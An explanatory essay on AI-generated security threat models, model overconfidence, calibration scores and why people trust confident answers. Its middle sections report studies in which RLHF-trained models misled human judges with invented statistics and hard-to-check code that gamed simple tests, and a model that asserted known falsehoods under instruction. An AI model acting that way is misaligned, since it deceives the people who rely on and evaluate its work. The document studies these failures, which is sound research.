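# Confident AI-written security analysis and whether human reviewers can judge it

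## What is a threat model, and why worry about confident machine-written ones?

Threat modelling is the part of security engineering in which people study a system's design, work out how someone might attack or misuse it, and decide how to respond. They record the analysis and the planned response in a threat model, which typically contains a description of the system, the assumptions behind the analysis and a list of potential threats, according to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*. For years people did this work themselves, but many now give it to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can turn a short description of a system into pages of orderly security analysis.

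A machine-written threat model sounds fluent and assured whether or not its content is right. The reviewer who decides whether to act on it may know little about security. The security engineer Adam Shostack, who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft and wrote *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, has argued that many reviewers are badly placed to make that decision.

### Four questions, a drawing and a checklist

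Shostack organises threat modelling around four questions. A team first asks "What are we working on?" and describes or draws the system. It then asks "What can go wrong?" and, for each problem it finds, "What are we going to do about it?" Finally, it reviews its work by asking "Did we do a good job?" Shostack (2024) recounts in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that the wording took from 2006 to 2014 to settle, and he discourages paraphrasing it. For example, if a team replaces the first question with "What are we building?", it drifts into analysing the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. In answer to the third question, a team may reduce a risk, remove it, pass it to someone else or knowingly accept it.

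Teams often answer the first question with a data flow diagram (DFD), a drawing of the system's users, processes and data stores, and the data that moves between them. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, including Shostack, adds dotted lines for trust boundaries, the borders between the parts of a system that its designers trust and the parts they do not. The article's worked example, a system for collecting sales figures, starts from a faulty drawing in which data goes into a database and nobody reads it. People who can read a database matter a good deal to its security, even though the customer had not mentioned any and a designer might call them out of scope.

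An imaginary clinic has a website for booking appointments. A patient's browser connects to the clinic's web server, which keeps accounts and appointments in a database. The server also sends reminders and password-reset codes to an outside message provider, which texts them to the patient. On the diagram, the server is a process, the database is a data store, and the browser and message provider are outside parties, or "interactors". Five arrows connect them: a request and a reply between browser and server, a query and a result between server and database, and the outgoing message from server to provider. One trust boundary separates the browser from the server, and another separates the server from the provider.

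For the second question, the classic aid is STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) presented it in *The threats to our products*, an internal article, when a Microsoft task force was recommending it to all the company's product teams. Each kind has a plain definition in Shostack's *stride chart* (2007) and an easy counterpart at the clinic:

| Threat | Meaning | At the clinic |
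|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating someone or something else | A stranger logs in as a patient |
| Tampering | Modifying data or code | Someone alters an appointment record |
| Repudiation | Claiming not to have performed an action | A patient denies having cancelled a visit |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to someone not authorised to see it | One patient reads another's bookings |
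| Denial of service | Denying or degrading service to users | A flood of requests takes the site down |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining capabilities without authorisation | A patient's account acquires a receptionist's powers |

Hernan and colleagues apply the checklist element by element. They consider all six kinds of threat for a process; tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for data stores and data flows; and spoofing and repudiation for interactors, the parties outside the system. For the clinic, that gives 6 candidate threats for the server, 3 for the database, 15 for the five data flows and 4 for the two outside parties. The total is 28, and none has yet been assessed for importance.

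Most of the 28 are bare formulas like "the patient can be spoofed". In the slides *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues show a similar formula, typical of traditional tools, next to an entry from a tool based on a language model. In the second entry, an attacker gets past a facial recognition login with a high-quality photograph or video of the legitimate user. An entry like that is appealing because it looks like the work of someone who has thought about the design.

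Reviewing belongs to the fourth question, which is the hardest to answer. Shostack first meant it as a largely mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, had found some threats and had filed tickets for them. A machine-written document can easily pass such checks, but they don't show whether the threats are the right ones. Hernan and colleagues conceded that there were no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which Shostack helped write, asks instead whether the team did a "good enough" job. He grants that this is also hard to assess.

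### Bogus threats and omissions

Suppose the clinic's two developers describe their site to a chatbot and get back a list of 40 threats. One entry, rated high, is SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the site runs them. But every query on this site is parameterised: the server sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. The entry is a *bogus threat*, a listed threat that does not apply to the system. (A purist might prefer to call it a real threat that the developers have already dealt with. Either way, the high rating is wrong about this site.)

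The list also doesn't cover the password-reset codes, which are readable at the message provider. A dishonest employee there, or an intruder in the provider's systems, could request a reset for a patient's account, read the code and log in as the patient. This is an *omission*, a real threat that the analysis doesn't list.

Two standard measures distinguish these errors. *Precision* is the share of accepted items that are real, and *recall* is the share of real items that are accepted. Suppose that 30 of the 40 entries apply to the clinic, and that a perfect analysis would find 50 threats. If the developers accept the whole list, precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Removing the SQL injection raises precision to about 77% but doesn't change recall. Recall rises only when someone adds a real threat that the list lacks, so adding the reset codes raises it to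 62%. Verreydt and colleagues observe that evaluations of model-written threats rely mostly on these two measures, but the clinic's developers could not compute recall because they wouldn't know the total number of real threats.

The two errors therefore call for different work. To catch the bogus threat, the reviewer tests a claim on the page by opening the code, checking how the server builds its queries, and then striking the entry out. Security researchers call this threat validation, and *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) describes a planned experiment on this task. An omission leaves no claim to test, so the reviewer has to go back to the system and ask again what can go wrong.

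Even the checklist may not be enough for that. The message provider is an interactor, so applying STRIDE element by element prompts questions about spoofing and repudiation there, but not disclosure. The flow from server to provider does prompt a question about disclosure, but a reviewer who knows that the connection is encrypted may dismiss it without considering the real problem, which is what the provider can read once the data arrives. Hernan and colleagues warn that threats often appear only when people join systems into larger ones, as the clinic has done by connecting its login to another company's computers.

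The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A bogus threat wastes an afternoon, and enough of them will persuade developers that threat modeling is pointless. A missed threat does no harm until an attacker finds it.

### Shostack's argument

Shostack made his case in *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The post carries no date, but Shostack (2025) announced it as new on 26 August 2025. The heart of it is one short paragraph that runs together several claims, and they do not stand or fall as a group:

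1. Language models are excellent at sounding confident.
2. People tend to think that others would not speak confidently unless they were confident, so a model's confident manner persuades them.
3. The output is generally tedious, and people get bored reading it.
4. Judging the output takes some skill in threat modelling.
5. The combination makes it doubtful that people can evaluate the output effectively.

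The first claim is about *expressed confidence*, which is how much certainty an answer conveys, through its tone or an explicit statement, regardless of how likely it is to be right. Shostack calls this "LLM-displayed confidence". The answer "SQL injection, severity: high" expresses a lot of confidence, but the clinic's developers can't tell from its tone whether the model has any information about how their server builds its queries.

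The second claim needs two inferences, and Shostack spells out only one of them. The reader infers from a confident tone that the speaker is confident, and from that confidence that the speaker knows the subject. Both are tolerable rules of thumb among colleagues, because people who are always sure and often wrong get a reputation for it. It is much less clear that either holds for a chatbot. In *How could LLMs change threat modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack quotes the same warning from Izar Tarandach, another practitioner: "Don't mistake confidence for accuracy". Tarandach adds that a model always produces an answer, even on matters of opinion.

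Shostack has since seen this tedium in his classes. In *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he reports that chatbots gave some of his students upwards of 50 pages.

The claim about skill is the most important. A skilled reviewer can discount the tone and knows which pages to skim, but an unskilled one, however alert and suspicious, still has no good way to think of the reset codes. The unskilled reviewer could ask for help, but a confident list that sounds finished gives them little reason to.

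The argument in the paragraph also has an unstated premise, that the analysis is wrong reasonably often. If models wrote excellent threat models, poor review would do little harm. Shostack defends this premise separately. He points to the quality of the training data and to limits on how models handle long inputs, and he suspects that a statistical model may not draw out the patterns that an experienced person recognises. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that a benchmark is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways that people do, and Shostack thinks this applies to threat modelling too. If it does, a reviewer who trusts the eleventh entry because the first ten were sound is relying on a habit that suits human authors but may not suit models. Shostack answers "I don't know" to the question of what this means for using models and evaluating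 their output.

All of this is an experienced practitioner's reasoning rather than data. He sells training in threat modelling and discloses that he sits on the advisory board of IriusRisk, a company with AI products for the same work, so he has commercial reasons both to criticise and to favour AI threat modelling.

In May 2026, Shostack gave an example in *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The technology site Tom's Hardware had published a chatbot's security audit of some sample code. (Shostack credits the answer to Claude, but the article was about GPT-5.4, so it is unclear which model wrote it.) He judged the audit's threat model bad, yet "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". Its list of assets mixes things worth stealing with attack methods and consequences, which makes it hard to act on. The threat model also starts with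 assets and attackers, whereas he would start with the four questions. The case is more an illustration of his argument than evidence for it, because Shostack did not test the answer on non-experts, one of his complaints is that it departs from his own framework, and he names no particular threat that it missed.

### The case for using a model anyway

In the same August 2025 post, Shostack warns against Pollyannas and Cassandras alike. He does not conclude that people should keep language models away from threat models, and concedes that a model might well improve the security of products compared with no threat modelling, or with threat modelling by untrained people. He expects a tuned set of prompts, which the team tests against evaluations, to do far better than casual chatting. Supplying the model with reference material may improve reliability dramatically, but he notes that "dramatically"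 is not a synonym for "sufficiently". He also admits that his intuition would not have predicted everything these models can already do.

The concession may be decisive for the clinic. If its developers had never asked what can go wrong, the list gives them 30 real threats they didn't have before. Checking the SQL injection entry against the code takes them an hour, and they would have missed the reset codes even without the list.

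The comparison changes if the list replaces something better. In his post on how language models could change threat modelling, Shostack writes that much of the value of threat modelling comes from people engaging in the work, for instance by noticing where a trust boundary belongs, and that this value is hard to record in a document. A finished list makes it easier to skip an hour at a whiteboard that might have led one of the clinic's developers to wonder who can read the text messages.

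Teams without trained people have the most to gain from a machine-written threat model, but on Shostack's account they are also the least able to judge one. They can still benefit if they fix the real problems it lists and keep looking for others, but they may end up worse off if its confident tone leads them to stop looking.

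## Why do language models sound sure when they are wrong?

The entry "SQL injection, severity: high" on the clinic's list sounds certain and is wrong. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, so when it wrote "high" it had also given some probability to "low". The clinic's developers see only the words, and how confident those words sound may have little to do with the probabilities. Whether the entry is correct depends on how the clinic's server builds its queries, not on the wording or the probabilities.

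*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares it to weather forecasting. When a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated even when the confidence of its prose is not, for instance if it writes in the same assured tone at 55% probability as at 99%.

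### Two ways to score confidence

To compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE), a researcher sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin she takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

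The *Brier score* does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *f* in each answer and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - o_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect on both. Suppose the chatbot puts a percentage beside ten of the clinic's threats, to show how likely each one is to apply:

| Stated confidence | Entries | Real threats | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
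|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 0.30 | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 0 | 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15, and the Brier score is 2.85 / 10 = 0.285. If the chatbot had marked all ten entries 60%, the ECE would be zero, since six of the ten are real, but the Brier score would fall only to 0.24. The average confidence would be accurate, but the developers still wouldn't know which four entries to remove. Neither score reflects the missed threat involving password-reset codes, because the chatbot gave no confidence for threats it didn't list.

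### Where the errors come from

A developer first trains a model to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, prove that a model at this stage can be expected to make certain kinds of errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Producing only valid statements is harder than judging whether a given statement is valid, and they show that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its rate of misjudgement.

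The clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, so it either has the date from its training text or doesn't. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. (Alan Turing devised the method of using the share of facts that occur once to estimate how much a sample has missed.) When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

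One such fact is how the clinic's server builds its queries, which appears nowhere in the training text. Unless the developers supply the code, the model can base its answer only on what is typical of booking sites.

But this first stage doesn't by itself make a model overconfident. The training objective penalises probabilities that are systematically too high or too low, so the model tends to be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and worse calibration after it. They also argue that false statements aren't inevitable, since a program could avoid them by looking up answers in a fixed database, doing sums with a calculator and otherwise replying "I don't know". This raises the question of why later training doesn't teach models to say "I don't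 know" more often.

### Grades that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute language models' confident errors to the way the models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than "I don't know", and a model with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.3 points by guessing.

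If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess scores an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so "I don't know" becomes the better reply. For any confidence threshold *t*, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (The paper prints 2 for that threshold, but this must be a slip, as its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in the instructions of mainstream tests, rather than only in special hallucination tests, which developers can more easily ignore.

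"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a benchmark, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so a developer who wants to top the leaderboard has a reason to release the one that guesses.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, and Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. But they don't measure how strongly leaderboards affect how developers train models, so the size of the effect is a matter of judgement. The same incentive could easily arise in threat modelling. A grader who scored threat models by recall alone would reward padding, because any extra entry might be real and a bogus one wouldn't lower the score.

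### How human ratings discourage hedging

Developers also train models on people's judgments of their answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate answers or choose the better of two, and the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces overconfidence partly to the raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The reward model learns to give such answers higher scores, so the language model learns to produce them.

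A model might write that the clinic's login form is vulnerable to SQL injection, or that it may be vulnerable and the developers should check whether the queries are parameterised. A rater who can see the code would choose the hedged answer, but one who can't has little to go on except the writing. If such raters favour the firmer answer even slightly, training will push everything the model writes in that direction. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the same point about references: a rater can look them up to tell a properly sourced answer from one that only appears to be, but that is expensive, and developers who collect preferences skip it.

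Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models of about seven billion parameters each and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 judges were hired through the freelancing site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes for each question. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

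After RLHF the judges approved more answers, but the answers were barely more correct. On items that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share that judges accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% in the reading task with a reward model based on general chat preferences. It rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The judges put in at least as much effort after RLHF, using the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spending slightly longer and writing slightly more tests on the programs.

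The answers had changed so that the judges' usual ways of checking them no longer worked. In one case the model supported a wrong choice with invented statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so judges resorted to running a few simple tests, and faulty programs often passed them all. This is to be expected, since training rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the answers improved and misled people far less often.

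Other researchers soon built on the result. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites it as compelling evidence that RLHF can push a model abruptly into a persuasive style. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to extend the experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

In the reading task, the reward model had no access to the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right, whether or not the answer was correct. The language model received the passage shortened to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), from an average of about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter almost every time. They then switched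 to a newer model, let it reason before answering and supplied the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had drifted from about 52% to 50%.

Their critique also has gaps. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They attribute the whole effect to the missing text, but when they removed the text again in a further run with the newer model, the model learned very little and did not start gaming the reward. The older model or some other detail must therefore have played a part. They accept the general claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that ordinary RLHF, with raters paid to do the job properly, produces an effect nearly this large.

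Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because real evaluators don't have time to read everything. This is a weak defence, since the paper presented its training as standard practice and never mentioned the omission, but it describes many reviewers fairly. A developer who reads a threat list without opening the code can judge it only by how it sounds, much like the reward model. The experiment still shows that people accept more wrong answers from a model whose training rewarded plausibility alone, though it gives little idea of how often commercial training comes close to this.

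### Models are surer of answers presented as their own

There is firmer evidence that the later stages of training damage calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability each model assigned to A, B, C and D. On average, assistant training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. Putting the questions in chat format raised ECE by another 0.027. For example, the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24. The comparison covers all of the assistant training, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from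 human preferences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point to earlier work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

Their main experiment tests whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The same answer appeared either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had written it, or in the user's part. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage it stated, and its choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

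| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence, six models (points) | Extra ECE, six models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 0.098 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 0.179 | 11.2 |
| Choice of phrase | 26.8 | 0.261 | 22.2 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average totals ran from about 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answers, and from about 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. The increase varied widely between models. The larger Llama model's stated percentage rose by only 1.5 points, and the larger Qwen3 model's rose by 35.

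The extra confidence is better supported than the harm to calibration. The design makes three quarters of the answers wrong, so anything that makes a model more confident across the board will worsen its ECE. On three other sets of questions, including mathematics problems and a version of MMLU without listed options, the average extra confidence was smaller on most measures, between 7.5 and 19.6 points.

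As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking how likely it is to be right. The clinic's developers could paste the SQL injection entry into a fresh conversation as their own claim. That should produce a less inflated estimate than asking "Are you sure?" beneath the original list. But the experiments covered only questions with definite answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to open-ended writing such as a threat model.

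### Has overconfidence shrunk?

The wording of older models' answers was a poor guide to whether they were right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested three models from 2024 by prompting them to answer MMLU questions with a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. In English, 11% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers, such as those with "I am 100% sure", were wrong, and across five languages 15% were. GPT-4o got about 19% of the English questions wrong overall, so its strong wording was some evidence that an answer was right. For the two Llama 3.1 models, 39% and 49% of the strongly worded answers were wrong, and accuracy was about the same whether the wording was strong or weak. The models had to be prompted for these phrases because they seldom express certainty or doubt in words otherwise. Their normal output is closer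 to a plain entry such as "severity: high".

*Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on medical exam questions in Arabic and English. The models' reported confidence still had only a limited correlation with whether their answers were right.

Much of the evidence about the leading commercial models comes from system cards, in which developers describe their own tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview treats calibration as part of honesty, meaning the model should express appropriate uncertainty and not guess when its confidence is low. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure.

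Progress since then has been less even. Anthropic reports in its card for Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions answered without looking anything up. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score, which penalises errors, is slightly lower. These two models closely resemble the pair that Kalai and colleagues imagined. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would rank Mythos 5.1 above Mythos 5. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions to assert things it had the information to recognise as false.

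OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The caution concerned alignment tests, which examine how the model behaves rather than whether its facts are right, but it applies equally to tests of factual honesty. Those tests tend to use questions with known answers, whereas no test designer has settled in advance whether a threat applies to a particular clinic.

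On this evidence, some leading models make fewer false claims and answer "I don't know" more readily than their predecessors, but the improvement is uneven across releases. A model's calibration score can also improve without its writing sounding any less sure. Suppose a model always writes as if it were 95% certain. If it is right 60% of the time, its expressed confidence is 35 points too high. If a later version writes the same way but is right 90% of the time, the gap falls to 5 points, and its remaining errors still sound as certain as its correct answers.

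## Why do people believe confident, fluent answers?

Errors that sound as certain as correct answers do harm mainly because tone usually influences readers. Psychologists were studying why years before today's chatbots appeared, in experiments with made-up financial advisers and courtroom witnesses.

### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would go up, and each got the direction right 18 times. One was reasonably well calibrated. The other made the same calls with 15 points more confidence, saying 80% where the first said 65%. According to a 2001 Wake Forest University press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, two thirds of the students would rather have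 hired the overconfident adviser. They also tended to think that he knew more and had been right more often. Price and Stone attribute this to the *confidence heuristic*, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and makes more correct judgements.

The students' judgment may have been more reasonable than it looks. The overconfident adviser was closer to the outcome whenever a stock moved as predicted, which happened with 18 of the 24 stocks. Someone who compared the advisers one stock at a time would therefore have found him better on most of them. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, add that the students made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they had little reason to track the advisers' accuracy carefully.

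### What happens when a confident speaker is caught out

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that confident witnesses lose more credibility than hesitant ones when they make a mistake. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the first of the paper's two experiments, in which 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain, and either made no visible error or got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made a visible error, but less credible when both got the time wrong.

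In the second experiment reported by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. At first they believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about their own activities earlier that day, they found the uncertain one more credible. The researchers conclude that people presume a speaker's confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about how well it matches the speaker's accuracy.

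Sah and colleagues tested what happens when that evidence is missing or has a price. Their 377 participants, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. After a first guess, each participant received a ten-pound weight range from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the person's whole body. The adviser's stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and the adviser was right about either all five photographs or none. Participants could then revise their guesses, and accurate guesses earned tickets in a prize draw.

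The table shows how far people moved from their first guess towards the advice, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser | Did accuracy matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | Yes: 0.82 if right, 0.53 if wrong |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | No: 0.77 if right, 0.79 if wrong |
| One lottery ticket each time | 0.77 | 0.54 | Not significantly |

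People followed accurate advisers when they had free feedback, and the small advantage of confident advisers was not statistically significant. Without free feedback, people couldn't tell good advice from bad and followed confident advisers instead.

Confidence also discouraged checking. When people had to pay for feedback, 53% of those with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Among buyers, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved towards the adviser. Those who never bought feedback moved 0.83 of the way towards a confident adviser and only 0.42 towards an unsure one. People chose whether to buy, so buyers and non-buyers may have differed from the start. The clinic's developers face a similar choice with "SQL injection, severity: high", since checking the code would take them an hour and the entry already looks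 settled.

When people had no feedback on a confident adviser's accuracy, they rated that adviser well below one they knew to be both confident and accurate. Yet they changed their answers just as much to match the untested adviser's advice. A reviewer who claims to be sceptical of chatbots may therefore still follow them.

People differ in how much they treat confidence as a sign of expertise. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself is highly certain.

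### Why the rule works for people and fails for models

Believing confident, fluent answers is often sensible when they come from people. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) explains that expressions of confidence help a team pool what its members know and recognise decisions it can trust. They help most when speakers sound sure much more often when they are right than when they are wrong.

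Suppose a human security consultant is right 60% of the time. She sounds sure in 80% of the cases where she is right and in 30% of those where she is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is right, given that she sounds sure, is

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{sure}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.48}{0.60} = 80\%$$

Now suppose a language model is also right 60% of the time, but sounds sure in 95% of the cases where it is right and 90% of those where it is wrong:

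$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{sure}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.57}{0.93} \approx 61\%$$

The consultant's assurance raises the chance that an answer is right from 60% to 80%, while the model's raises it by about one point. A reader who treats the model like the consultant will therefore think its confident answers have an 80% chance of being right, when the chance is about 61%.

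The difference is easier to see in 100 answers from each:

| | Sounds sure and is right | Sounds sure and is wrong | Sounds unsure and is right | Sounds unsure and is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Model | 57 | 36 | 3 | 4 |

A client who checks only the answers the consultant hesitates over will check 40 answers and find 28 of the consultant's 40 errors. A client who does the same with the model will check 7 answers, find 4 errors and miss the other 36.

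These invented numbers understate how informative some models' confidence is. In tests by Rathi and colleagues, strong wording raised the chance that GPT-4o's English answer was right from about 81% to 89%. From the same starting point, the consultant's assurance would raise it to about 92% and the invented model's to 82%, so GPT-4o was closer to the consultant. The larger Llama model's strong wording was no more informative than the invented model's. But readers seldom get even GPT-4o's modest signal in ordinary output, because models rarely use such wording unprompted.

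People are not perfectly calibrated either. In an experiment Bittel describes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, both human participants and four language models tended to overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as trivia. The heuristic only requires that speakers tend to sound less sure when they are wrong, and the consultant does, even though she sounds sure about 12 of her 40 errors.

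Readers probably apply the rule to models because they also apply much else that they know about people. A friend who is fussy about grammar probably also writes good sentences, and MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people make similar generalisations about models. A developer who has seen a chatbot explain SQL injection perfectly may assume it also knows whether a particular website is vulnerable. That would be a reasonable assumption about a human expert, because someone who could explain the attack so well would normally have looked at the code before rating the risk.

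### Does easy reading make a claim seem true?

*Fluency* is the ease with which a text reads, and readers may take this too as a sign that a claim is right. In a classic experiment, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in colours that were easy to read, such as red, and others in colours that were harder to read, such as yellow. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at the rate expected by chance and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often, although colour has no bearing on where a city is.

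*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many other things that make information easier to take in, including legible handwriting and fonts, clear sound and a familiar accent. Making something easier to perceive also makes people like it more, according to *Relative Processing Fluency*, a short review by Wänke and Hansen (2015).

The colour effect may be fragile, however. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes two online experiments, one preregistered, that tried to reproduce a later finding that a statement seems truer when it is suddenly easier to read than the ones before it. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but neither the contrast nor a sudden change in it affected whether they thought the statements were true.

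These experiments offer weak support for the idea that a chatbot's smooth prose makes the threats it lists believable. They varied the colour of one-line facts, whereas a chatbot's advantage lies in grammar, layout and command of jargon. Repetition is a better candidate, because researchers have found far more reliably that people are more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen it before. When a threat model mentions SQL injection in its summary, table and recommendations, the reader sees the claim three times with no added evidence.

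### What people think models know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025), asked 301 participants, recruited online in the United States, to judge real model output. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of the models' internal confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% of them right.

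Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. "There's a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know," Steyvers said in an announcement from UC Irvine (2025). He and his colleagues call this disconnect the *calibration gap*. On the multiple-choice questions, the models were overconfident, and their readers were even more overconfident.

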